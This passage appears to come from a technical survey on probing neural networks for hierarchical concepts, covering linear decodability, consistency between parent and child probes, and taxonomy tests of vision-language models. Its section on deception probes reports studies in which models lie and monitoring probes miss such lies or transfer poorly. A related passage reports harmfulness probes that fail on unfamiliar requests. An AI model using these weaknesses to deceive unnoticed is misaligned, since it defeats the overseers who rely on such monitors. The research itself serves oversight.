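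This result is compatible with Malashin and colleagues' finding that no early layer was sufficient for coarse categories, because the two studies measure different things. Two clusters can form while many individual images still lie on the wrong side of any flat boundary between them. Layer 97 is also well past the middle of the network, so even the coarse peaks appear fairly late. Because the method doesn't use labels, it cannot produce an arbitrary grouping chosen by a researcher, so the split between animals and objects is good evidence that the network itself separates them.

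Longer training may weaken the hierarchy again. Malashin and colleagues compared the distances between classes in the activations with their distances in WordNet. In the upper layers, the correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. This fits a known tendency called neural collapse. If training continues after the network classifies all its training images correctly, the activations for each class converge towards a single point, and these points become more equally spaced. In a fully collapsed network, dogs would be no closer to wolves than to teapots, and a linear probe could separate any group of classes as easily as the mammals. Malashin and colleagues did not observe full collapse. In a ResNet-152 trained under conditions that favour it, the class centres still reflected the WordNet hierarchy in the last epoch,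 though less clearly than before.

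## When a parent concept cannot be decoded linearly

A linear probe for "mammal" can have low accuracy even when the network distinguishes every mammal from every bird, because the network may encode the distinction nonlinearly. Accuracy can also be low because the network doesn't represent mammals as a group, or because some of the labels are wrong. Low accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause, and the remedies differ. The cause also matters for the rest of the hierarchy, because top-down correction passes the parent probe's errors on to the child concepts.

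### Non-members among the children

Sometimes a linear probe cannot decode the parent concept because of how the clusters are arranged, as in the earlier example where the sparrows lie between the dogs and the whales. A linear probe for "mammal" then misclassifies some of its training examples however long it trains, although the maximum of the child scores still identifies the mammals. This rarely happens with tight clusters, because activations usually have thousands of dimensions. It is more likely when a researcher first reduces the dimension of the activations, or when the clusters are wide enough to overlap.

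Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, show how the problem can arise at the last step of a language model. For an activation z, the model gives each token j the score W_j·z + b_j, and the token with the highest score wins. They define the concept "dog" as the region, or cell, where the token "dog" wins. The cell of token j contains the points for which

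|z − c_j|² − ν_j, with c_j = W_j/2 and ν_j = b_j + |W_j|²/4

is smaller than for any other token. Expanding the square gives |z|² − (W_j·z + b_j), so the smallest value belongs to the token with the highest score. Geometers call this division of space a Laguerre-Voronoi diagram.

Every cell is convex, so a hyperplane can separate any two of them. A category such as "mammal" is a union of cells, which need not be convex. For example, suppose z is one-dimensional, and dog, sparrow and whale have weights W = −1, 0 and 1 and biases 0, 0.5 and 0. "Sparrow" then wins between −0.5 and 0.5, with "dog" below and "whale" above. This model can classify all three animals correctly, yet no linear probe can decode "mammal" from z.

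Ma and Wolfinger derive a condition for separating two categories, which can be checked by linear programming. The condition is stricter than a probe needs because it applies to every activation in a cell, including those the model never produces. It also requires a gap between the categories. A model without biases never has such a gap, because shrinking an activation toward zero doesn't change which output scores highest, so all cells meet at zero. Ma and Wolfinger note that most current models have no biases at this step.

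Their experiment uses ordinary linear probes instead. The probes had to separate WordNet's animals from its plants, and its events from its terms for cognition, with one vector per word. Ma and Wolfinger compared three kinds of vector: the whitened unembedding vectors of Park and colleagues, the word's final activation, and a Laguerre version that lifts each cell's centre into an extra dimension, at height |c_j|² − ν_j. These are the average error rates over 500 random samples of words:

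| Vector for each word | Phi-2, animal or plant | Phi-2, event or cognition | Gemma-2-2B, animal or plant | Gemma-2-2B, event or cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened unembedding | 12.1% | 21.3% | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| Final activation | 14.5% | 19.2% | 14.8% | 22.6% |
| Laguerre | 11.1% | 18.0% | 10.8% | 20.6% |

Mixing the words of the two categories at random raised the errors to between 48% and 50%, so the number of dimensions does not explain the success with the real categories. The evidence for the Laguerre vectors is weaker. They did best in three of the four comparisons, but by at most 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation between samples. The height |c_j|² − ν_j also equals −b_j, so in a model without biases it adds nothing to the unembedding vector. The choice of categories made a larger difference than the choice of vectors. Events and cognition were harder to separate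 than animals and plants with every kind of vector.

### Information in a non-linear form

A layer can also contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract, even when the children aren't linearly decodable either. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, argued that linear methods for explaining image classifiers overlook such cases. One of their examples is a diagnosis that requires symptoms A and B together, or C and D together, but does not follow from a mixture such as A and C. A linear score adds one weight per symptom, so

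score(A, B) + score(C, D) = score(A, C) + score(B, D)

because both sides contain all four weights and the bias twice. The two scores on the left cannot both be above zero while the two on the right are below it.

They expected linear classifiers to struggle in early layers, where the features are not yet abstract enough, and in late layers, where the network has mixed concepts into higher-level ones. Their alternative freezes the network up to the chosen layer and trains a copy of the remaining layers to detect the concept, starting from the original weights. For example, in a network that classifies coloured digits, the copy might be trained to detect "red". They reasoned that if the network uses a concept, its later layers must have a suitable structure for extracting it, so if the retrained copy cannot detect the concept, the concept cannot have influenced the output.

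This argument assumes that training finds suitable weights whenever they exist, which nobody can guarantee. Success is even harder to interpret, because the copy may have learned to compute something that the original never computes. A probe with just one hidden layer learned most of Hewitt and Liang's random tags, and a copy of half a network has far more capacity. Later work on image classifiers supports the prediction about early layers but not the one about late layers. In the networks that Malashin and colleagues probed, the broad groups became easier to decode until almost the last layer. However, those groups consist of the network's own output classes, and a concept irrelevant to the task might well become harder to decode in late layers.

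*Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about text. The researchers studied nine language models, including word2vec, BERT and GPT-2. Linear transformations did not recover the structure of WordNet, so they inferred that the models do not encode meaning in linear subspaces. Their own probe took the vectors of two concepts from separate sentences, compressed and joined them, and passed them through a hidden layer of 384 units to predict whether one concept was an ancestor of the other. No concept appeared in both training and test data. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.77 for word2vec to 0.84 for one version of RoBERTa. Accuracy was about 50% when random vectors replaced the real ones.

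The non-linear probe clearly found real information, but this doesn't show that parent concepts can't be decoded linearly. The linear method that Aspillaga and colleagues cite comes from research on grammar and, like the distance probe of Dawes and colleagues, has to match distances in a tree. A network can fail that test even if a hyperplane separates each parent concept well. An ordinary linear classifier on the joined child and candidate parent vectors would also have failed for any network. It scores the two vectors separately and adds the results, so its scores for (dog, mammal) and (sparrow, bird) have the same sum as those for (dog, bird) and (sparrow, mammal). It therefore can't score both correct pairs above both wrong ones. This is the same problem as with the four symptoms. The task needed a hidden layer because of how it combined two vectors, which is little evidence of how a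 model stores "mammal".

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* later recovered parent concepts with linear maps, but it used a separate map for each level of the hierarchy. A single linear map may therefore still not work for all of WordNet. The paper also used newer and larger models, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the method.

### Children with nothing in common

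Suppose a network detects dogs by their fur and whales by their flukes, but has no feature shared by both. A mammal probe trained on dogs and whales adds the fur and fluke directions together. It recognises new photographs of dogs and whales, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal a problem, but it has no basis for classifying a bat as a mammal. Adding bats to the training data would fix this for bats but not for other unfamiliar mammals. The held-out-child test is designed to expose the problem by testing the probe on a kind of mammal left out of training.

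But failing that test doesn't prove that the children share nothing. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give an example in which the parent is "true statement" and the children are affirmative and negated statements. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

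In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement.

The toy hierarchy shows the same reversal if the mixed axis is longer than the class axis, because a mammal probe trained on dogs and sparrows then labels whales as non-mammals and penguins as mammals. For true and false statements, the class axis is a general truth direction, and the mixed axis is a direction that indicates truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. At layer 7, the mixed direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for only about 10%. They were about equal at layer 12, and the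 general direction dominated in later layers. The two children, affirmative and negated statements, therefore already shared a truth direction at layer 7, but a probe trained on only one of them relied mainly on the mixed direction.

Poulis and colleagues also found that no single layer was best for all tasks. The truth of simple facts became decodable in early layers, whereas the truth of sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", or of statements that require counting cities in a list, became decodable in much later layers.

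### Categories that the network does not share

An ontology may group things that a network's training does not lead it to group. Whales and dogs are both mammals, but a network trained on photographs may place whales near sharks because both appear in water. In that case, the mammal probe's errors will be concentrated in one child concept, whales, and will recur across layers, probe types and perhaps networks. A different grouping, such as "land mammals", should be much easier to decode. The researcher should choose the new grouping on one set of examples and test it on another, because some of the many possible groupings will fit by chance.

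Residual classes, such as Malashin and colleagues' group of "others" (neither animals nor artifacts), pose a related problem. Members of such a class may have nothing in common except that they don't belong to the other classes. If animals lie at one end of an axis and artifacts at the other, the rest may lie in between, where no single boundary can separate them from both. Labeling an input "other" when the animal and artifact probes are both negative may then work better than a direct probe for "others".

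When a concept has several parents defined by different principles, a linear probe may work for one parent and fail for another. WordNet places "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal". A probe for "canine" can use the similarity between dogs and wolves, but a probe for "domestic animal" has to separate them. If the first probe succeeds and the second fails on the same photographs of dogs, a general problem with the dogs' activations does not explain the failure.

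Few cases have been documented. The closest comes from Aspillaga and colleagues, who found that all nine models did badly on "taxonomic groups", though not on related categories such as "social group". They suspected that the sentences were the cause, because in many of them another concept could replace the original one without making the sentence wrong. Alternatively, the models might not organise living things as biologists do. Their probe generally did better on broader concepts than on specific ones, so being a parent does not in itself make a concept harder to decode.

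### Misleading data

The problem may be mislabeled examples rather than the network or the ontology. Suppose 1,000 photographs with labels such as "sofa" serve as negative examples for "mammal", but 200 of them also show a dog. A perfect mammal probe would classify those 200 as mammals, so its measured accuracy on the negatives would be only 80%. Training on these mislabeled examples also makes the probe worse. One way to check for this problem is to look at the negative examples that the probe scores highest. If most of them contain mammals, the labels need correcting.

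One child may also make up most of the parent's examples. If 950 of 1,000 mammal photographs show dogs, a probe that detects only dogs still finds 95% of the mammals. Measuring accuracy separately for each child shows that the probe fails on other mammals, such as whales. If accuracy on whales improves when training weights every child equally, the imbalance was at least part of the cause.

A probe can also learn the style of a dataset instead of the concept. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes on two Gemma 3 models to detect harmful requests. On new requests from the same sources, accuracy was between 98.8% and 100%. On harmful requests from two other collections, it was between 0% and 34%, and lower for the larger model. On harmless instructions from another source, it was between 79% and 91%, so the probes classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless, whether or not they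 were. According to the paper, the probes may have learned superficial patterns in the wording. It suggests comparing them with a simple classifier that uses only short sequences of words. If the classifier does equally well, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects harmfulness. The new collections may also contain other kinds of harm, so this result alone doesn't show whether the training data was misleading or the child concepts have nothing in common.

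### Deception as a parent concept

Researchers who want to monitor AI systems would like one probe for "deception", a parent concept whose children include fabrication, concealment and bluffing. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested such a probe on Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model identical factual statements as its answers, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They then tested the probe on ten datasets in which the model had written its own honest and deceptive answers.

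The generic probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, selected from many on a small validation sample, reached 0.721. Other probes were trained with instructions for 16 specific types of deception, and picking the best of these for each dataset gave 0.797. By contrast, probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

The most striking improvement, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on questions where a role put the model under pressure to lie. In one, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and was asked about software faults in the 737 MAX. It answered truthfully, but the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may respond to a departure from what the role demands, whereas a probe for outright lies responds more to whether the statement is correct.

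Choosing the best probe after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit of specific probes. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset. It was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. In artificial datasets for the 16 types, the matching probe beat the generic one 12 times but ranked among the top three only 8 times. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the specific probes partly detect a shared intention to deceive. There is therefore good evidence that deception is several things, but it doesn't show that the types are unrelated. The gap between 0.797 and 0.993 also suggests that much of what the within-dataset probes use is specific to a dataset and not to a type of deception.

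Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried two of the obvious remedies, a deeper layer and a quadratic probe, which can use products of activation values. They trained probes on other examples of lying and tested them on four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. The depths are fractions of the way through the network, and the figures are AUCs:

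| The model lies about | Linear, 20% depth | Linear, 66% depth | Quadratic, 20% depth | Quadratic, 66% depth | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fact about itself, such as being an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.75–0.82 |
| having hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.94–0.95 |

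Neither remedy helped reliably. The last column is not quite comparable with the others, because those probes use activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the answer had been deceptive. Reversing the probe's outputs would turn the values near 0.13 into about 0.87, so these lies differ strongly from honest answers along the probe's direction, but the difference has the wrong sign. Perhaps a false denial of dangerous knowledge resembles an honest refusal.

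*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that deception has no universal direction. Its probes scored 0.61 to 0.80 with one dimension and above 0.90 with five or more, and they did not transfer between domains. Only the failed transfer supports the conclusion. The improvement with five dimensions is compatible with linear decodability, because a weighted sum of five directions is itself a single direction in the full space.

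Other broad concepts divide in similar ways. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examined models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning. Linear probes could decode both the models' harmful behaviour and their self-assessments, but the two directions were almost perpendicular, and neither probe transferred reliably to the other task. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that two forms of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user excessively, are separate behaviours.

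### Evidence for a shared direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most important contrary result. It trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five types of truth, such as facts, logic and ethics, and for two unusual forms of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer for the user's. In the other form, the prompt asks for false statements, so a true statement violates the user's expectation. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the type it was trained on. Probes for the five types of truth also worked on each other's examples, but scored only about 0.55 on the two forms of lying. However, a single linear probe trained on all seven types worked on all of them.

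This shows that a linear probe can decode the parent well even when a probe trained on one child fails to transfer to another. It doesn't show that the children share a direction, because, as Ying and colleagues suggest, a probe trained on all of them can add up a separate direction for each. A useful control would be to reverse the labels for some of the children and retrain the joint probe. If the new probe did equally well, the original probe's success would not be evidence that the children share anything.

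They also explain why the usual comparison of probe directions can mislead. The ordinary cosine gives equal importance to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. They used a weighted version instead:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the weight vectors of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. If u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3), their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes will mostly disagree. But if the variance is 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, the weighted cosine is 0.83, and the probes will mostly agree. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

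Transfer also depends on the model's training. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat-trained version. A direction that detects a concept may also control it poorly. Steering a smaller Llama model along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the specific directions strengthened it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a gap between detecting deception and controlling it.

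The model's ability may also matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to logical variants and short question answering, and that only capable models had a consistent truth direction. It is therefore risky to infer from one model that a parent concept has no linear form.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found what looks like an extreme case of sharing for harmfulness. They trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request in Llama 3.1 8B, and in all but one layer a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 weight vectors. But each probe had only ten harmful prompts, and all seem to have used the same ten harmless ones. Reusing the harmless prompts can by itself make the probes agree. Suppose the centres of the harmful kinds are perpendicular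 vectors of length 1, and the harmless centre is 10 from the origin in a direction perpendicular to all of them. Then the vectors from the harmless centre to any two harmful centres have a cosine of 0.99. The common direction may therefore represent whatever distinguishes those ten harmless prompts from the rest.

Shah and colleagues also used the highest score among the 55 probes as the parent's score. The separate probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on familiar data, while this combination averaged 0.65 on new harmful requests and mathematics problems. Taking the highest score therefore does not solve the problem of unfamiliar child concepts.

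### A diagnostic order

A researcher whose parent probe performs poorly should first compare it with the maximum of the child probes on the same held-out examples. If the maximum does much better and the parent probe also fails on its training data, non-members probably lie among the children in activation space. If the parent probe fits its training data but misses examples of one child, imbalance is more likely. The maximum needs its own threshold because false positives accumulate across probes. If 55 independent probes each wrongly accept 1% of negatives, their maximum wrongly accepts 42%. If the parent probe does better than the maximum, the children may be hard to tell apart, which need not harm the parent probe. If both fail, the researcher should check the labels before attributing the failure to the network. None of these results shows whether the network itself combines the children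 into a parent.

The next step is to compare both linear methods with a small non-linear probe, such as one with a single hidden layer. If the non-linear probe clearly beats them on new examples, the probed layer contains the information in a non-linear form. The researcher should also train this probe on random groupings of the leaves, since it may have enough capacity to learn those as well. If the non-linear probe also fails on the parent concept, the information may be missing, or the probe may have had too few examples or noisy labels.

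Repeating the linear probe at other layers shows whether the concept becomes easier to decode linearly in later layers. If the probe fails at layer 7 but succeeds at layer 20, the failure doesn't generalize to the whole network. The highest accuracy among 32 layers is partly due to luck, so choosing the layer requires separate validation data. If the probe fails at every layer, it may be reading the wrong token.

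The held-out-child test comes last, and even a parent probe that has passed every other test needs it. An AUC near 0.5 on the held-out child suggests that the probe learned nothing relevant to that child, while an AUC near 0 indicates a strong direction with the wrong sign. In either case, the researcher can train on more children and test again on one left out. If transfer improves as training children are added, the children probably share a direction that could not be identified from one child alone. If only one child keeps failing, the ontology may group it with the wrong concepts, and testing a new grouping on fresh examples can support that explanation. If every child fails when held out, each probably has its own distinguishing feature, at least in the layers and models tested.

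## Consistency between parent and child predictions

These tests evaluate each probe separately, so a parent probe can pass all of them and still give a prediction that contradicts its child probes' predictions for the same input.

### What counts as consistent

Yes/no predictions for an input are consistent if every concept marked "yes" has all its ancestors marked "yes". In the toy hierarchy, {animal, mammal, dog} is consistent, and so is the empty set, which is the correct prediction for a chair. The set {animal, dog} is inconsistent because "mammal" is missing. Checking each concept against its direct parents is enough, because if a concept is marked "yes" and one of its ancestors "no", then somewhere on the path between them a child is marked "yes" and its parent "no".

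Scores are consistent if s_child ≤ s_parent on every link. This is stricter than requiring consistent yes/no predictions at a single cut-off. For example, scores of 0.8 for "mammal" and 0.9 for "dog" are inconsistent, but a cut-off of 0.5 gives "yes" for both. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 gives "dog" without "mammal". Consistent scores prevent such violations at every cut-off, provided that all concepts share it. If the cut-off is 0.7 for "mammal" and 0.5 for "dog", scores of 0.6 and 0.55 are consistent but still give "dog" without "mammal". A parent's cut-off should therefore never be higher than its child's.

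Some decoders instead pick one label at each level. Their choices are consistent if each label lies under the one chosen a level above. Linear Hierarchical Encoding is such a decoder, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* gives examples of its choices for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Item | Chosen labels, narrow to broad | Correct labels | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leping | India, Eastern Asia, Asia | China, Eastern Asia, Asia | No |
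| Dolphin | Cetacea, fish | Cetacea, mammal | No |
| Information retrieval and search behavior | information systems, computer science, social sciences | information systems, computer science, physical sciences | No |
| The New York Times Company | consumer goods company, company | media company, company | Yes |

For Leping, a Chinese city, the narrow label is wrong and the broad ones are right. The reverse is true for the dolphin. A violation therefore shows that at least one prediction is wrong, but not which one. These errors are unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge, since the test included only facts that the model had gotten right on multiple-choice questions. The examples do not show how common violations are.

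### Consistent, correct and calibrated

The choices for the New York Times Company are wrong but consistent, because a consumer goods company is a company. Similarly, a decoder that labels a whale "sparrow", "bird" and "animal" obeys the hierarchy rule. If every prediction is correct, none can violate the rule, so a violation means that at least one prediction is wrong. Researchers can therefore use violations to find errors in unlabelled data, but they will miss every error that is consistent with the hierarchy.

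Two probes can contradict each other even if both are calibrated. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the inputs that it scores 0.6 belong to the concept. Suppose a mammal probe gives 0.5 to 20 photographs, of which six show dogs, four show whales, and the other ten show no mammals. It is calibrated on them because half show mammals. A dog probe gives 0.6 to ten of these photographs, including all six dogs, and 0 to the rest, so it is calibrated too. But the ten photographs that it scores 0.6 have a higher dog score than mammal score.

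If both scores were the true probabilities given the same activation, this could not happen, because a dog is always a mammal. The probes in the example are calibrated on average over different groups of photographs, which is a weaker property. Conversely, a decoder that gives every concept a score of 0.9 for every input is consistent but badly calibrated.

### Why flat probes must conflict somewhere

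Better training can reduce violations, but it cannot make linear probes for a branching hierarchy consistent on every possible activation. A linear probe accepts all activations on one side of a hyperplane, a region called a half-space. For the probes never to predict "dog" without "mammal", the dog half-space must lie inside the mammal half-space.

Scale the two weight vectors to length 1 and call them d and m. If they point in different directions, consider moving the activation along u = d − m. The weighted sums of the two probes then change in proportion to

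d·u = 1 − d·m and m·u = d·m − 1

The first number is positive and the second is negative, so moving far enough along u from any starting point leads to an activation that the dog probe classifies as a dog and the mammal probe classifies as not a mammal. This can be avoided only if d and m are equal. Both probes then compare m·h with a threshold, and the dog threshold must be at least as high as the mammal threshold for their predictions to be consistent.

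The same argument applies to whales, so the whale probe must use the direction m as well. But then the dog and whale probes also differ only in their thresholds, and the half-space with the higher threshold lies inside the other. Either everything the dog probe accepts also counts as a whale, or the reverse. Two siblings that exclude each other therefore cannot both have linear probes that are consistent with their parent everywhere. Scores impose an even stricter condition. The dog score can stay below the mammal score everywhere only if

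(w_dog − w_mammal)·h + (b_dog − b_mammal) ≤ 0

for every h, which requires the two weight vectors to be identical in length as well as direction.

In the earlier toy hierarchy, with class axis x and habitat axis y, dogs are centred at (2, −2) and sparrows at (−2, −2), with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the mammal probe computes x and the dog probe computes x − y − 2. Both classify all four centres correctly, but the dog score exceeds the mammal score wherever y is below −2, which includes half of the dogs and half of the sparrows. For most of these dogs, both scores are above 0.5, so the yes/no predictions still agree. However, about 6% of all sparrows are classified as "dog" but not "mammal".

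Lowering the dog probe's bias from −2 to −3 reduces the share of dogs and sparrows with inconsistent scores from 50% to 16%, but raises the share of dogs the probe misses from 8% to 24%.

Linear probes for parent and child concepts may well give consistent predictions on all the data a researcher has, because a network does not produce every possible activation. Their predictions may still conflict on new inputs, especially unusual ones whose activations lie far from the training examples. Guaranteeing consistency requires a non-linear step, such as predicting "dog" only if the dog and mammal probes are both positive. The region classified as "dog" is then a wedge bounded by two hyperplanes, which no single linear probe can produce.

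### How small errors add up

Even accurate probes can produce many violations in a deep hierarchy. Suppose a leaf has three ancestors, and the probe for each ancestor detects it in 95% of the inputs that show the leaf. If the errors are independent, all three ancestors are present for

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7%

of the correctly detected leaves, and the other 14.3% have a broken chain. With 14 ancestors, the number that WordNet gives for "dog", the share of broken chains rises to 51%. To keep it below 1% with just three ancestors, each probe would have to detect about 99.7% of its examples.

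Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because all the probes read the same activation and an unclear photograph can cause several of them to err at once. The share of broken chains would be only 5% if the three probes always erred on the same inputs, and 15% if no two ever did. The independent case is therefore close to the worst one, and a researcher should measure the rate directly instead of calculating it from the accuracies.

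### Measures of consistency and how to game them

The most direct measure is the share of active children whose parent is also active. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* defines it as

consistency = 1 − (links with the child active and the parent inactive) / (links with the child active)

with both counts taken over all inputs. In the example with three ancestors, each active child lacks its direct parent 5% of the time, so this measure gives 95%, although 14.3% of the leaves have a broken chain. Researchers who care about whole chains should count those as well.

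A decoder can get a perfect consistency score by activating every concept for every input. More generally, if a decoder activates each concept at random with probability q, its expected consistency is about q, so activating more concepts raises the score even when the choices are random. The paper therefore compares models at matched sparsity, adjusting one model's cut-off until both activate the same number of concepts on average.

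A consistency score means little unless the researcher also reports how many concepts were active. For example, one baseline model scores concepts by the similarity between the image and the concept's name. On photographs of scenes, its consistency was 0.63 at the loosest of four settings and 0.08 at the strictest, where far fewer concepts were active.

Even when sparsity is matched, an inaccurate decoder can avoid violations by activating only broad categories. In the toy hierarchy, a decoder that marks every photograph "animal" and "mammal", and nothing else, never violates the rule. If a third of the photographs show chairs, a perfect decoder also activates two concepts per photograph on average, so the two decoders have equal sparsity. Measures based on scores have a similar weakness, because a decoder that gives all concepts the same score has no violations.

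*The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) avoids these tricks by counting only correct predictions. Its main measure, hierarchical consistent accuracy, is the share of images for which a model picks the right label at every level. The supplement adds three more lenient measures: the share of levels with the right label, the longest unbroken run of right labels as a share of all levels, and the share of adjacent pairs of levels where both labels are right.

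These measures combine consistency with accuracy and can rank an inconsistent set of answers above a consistent one. The following table compares two sets of answers in a six-level taxonomy. In the first, only the third label is wrong, and it is a sibling of the right one. In the second, the first three labels are right, and the other three follow a wrong branch to a wrong leaf.

| Measure | Only level 3 wrong | Wrong branch from level 4 |
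|---|---|---|
| Links that obey the hierarchy | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Levels right | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Longest unbroken run | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Adjacent pairs right | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Whole path right | No | No |

Only the measure in the first row shows that the second set of answers is consistent. The whole-path measure also has a loophole. It can never exceed accuracy on the leaves, but a system can reach that limit by predicting only the leaf and looking up its ancestors. BioCLIP2, an image model specialised in biology, picked the right species for 95.3% of plant photographs but the whole path for only 37.9%. Looking up the ancestors would raise the second figure to 95.3% without any change to the model.

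### Do vision-language models agree across levels?

Tan and colleagues used these measures to test vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. They wrote about a million multiple-choice questions covering six taxonomies. For each photograph, the model had to choose the correct label from four options at every level of the taxonomy, such as a bird's order, family, genus and species. The wrong options were the three other labels at that level that another image model rated most similar to the photograph.

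All the models had trouble staying on the correct path through the hierarchy. In one error, a model recognised an anemone fish but called it an invertebrate. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest open model in the study, and for the proprietary GPT-4o. The "broken" columns, calculated from the other figures, give the share of correctly identified leaves for which the model made a mistake at a higher level.

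| Taxonomy | Qwen, leaf right | Qwen, path right | Qwen, broken | GPT-4o, leaf right | GPT-4o, path right | GPT-4o, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 75.0% | 66.4% | 12% | 87.3% | 82.0% | 6% |
| ImageNet animals | 80.5% | 64.1% | 20% | 85.5% | 67.7% | 21% |
| iNaturalist animals | 54.2% | 35.7% | 34% | 63.8% | 43.0% | 33% |
| iNaturalist plants | 55.0% | 32.8% | 40% | 63.0% | 35.5% | 44% |
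| ImageNet artifacts | 85.6% | 21.1% | 75% | 86.1% | 27.6% | 68% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Some of the inconsistency comes from guessing. If Qwen picks at random whenever it doesn't recognise a plant, about 27% of its correct species answers are luck, and its answers at other levels need not match them. Inconsistency on artifacts comes partly from the taxonomy. Tan and colleagues note that WordNet's intermediate categories for artifacts are vague, and that many of the photographs show several objects.

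The difficulty of the wrong options also matters. When the researchers chose them at random, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right for 70.1% of the plants instead of 17.7%. Even then, it got at least one higher level wrong for a quarter of the species it identified correctly. Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference. Including the complete bird taxonomy in the prompt lowered whole-path accuracy from about 44% to 33%.

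### Where the information is lost

To test whether the problem lay in the image processing, Tan and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a separate classifier for each level of the taxonomy. They averaged the activations over all image tokens at three points: after the image encoder, after the projector that converts its output for the language model, and at the language model's last layer. At all three points, the probes were more accurate on the leaves than the model's own answers and got the whole path right much more often, although nothing in their training linked one level to another. The probes performed about equally well at each point. The information is therefore still present at the last layer, but the model does not fully use it in its answers.

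The comparison favours the probes somewhat. Unlike the model, they were trained on labelled photographs from the same datasets, and the researchers reported the best test result reached during training. Fine-tuning the model gives a fairer comparison. With ten training photographs for each of 3,771 plant species, the model identified 47.7% of the plants, up from 41.6%. The probes, trained on the same number per species, reached about 65%.

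Tan and colleagues then replaced each photograph with the name of the species and asked the same questions about the higher levels. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right for only 64% of plants and 64% of birds. They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck in open vision-language models. The fine-tuning results support this conclusion better than it appears from the raw figures. For plants, fine-tuning raised whole-path accuracy on the text questions by 21 percentage points. Among correct species identifications from photographs, the share with a fully correct path rose by almost as much, from 42% to 62%. For iNaturalist animals, however, accuracy rose by only 5 points on photographs, compared with 14 on text.

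The language model's activations seem to contain more of the taxonomy than its answers show. Linear probes on its deeper layers recovered the whole path from a plant's name almost perfectly, even for species held out of training. But this test may be easy. Every higher category of the test species also appeared in the training data, and the supplement's example of a species name is "Panthera leo", whose first word is the genus. If the plant names had the same form, a probe could identify the genus from the name and learn the levels above it from the training labels.

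The bottleneck may be different in proprietary models. GPT-4o got the whole path right for 98.8% of the birds and 96.9% of the iNaturalist animals when given their names, but it was much less consistent on photographs, especially those of the iNaturalist animals. Tan and colleagues could not probe its activations, and they warn against extending their conclusion to proprietary models.

They also found that a model can answer inconsistently even when it has the orthogonality that Park and colleagues reported between parent vectors and refinements. Qwen2.5-7B had this geometry despite its poor results. Gemma-2B, the model in Park and colleagues' main experiments, got the whole path right for only 1.1% of the ImageNet animals when given their names. The question format may explain part of this failure, since a version trained to follow instructions reached 16.7%.

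## Correcting predictions from the top down, and the alternatives

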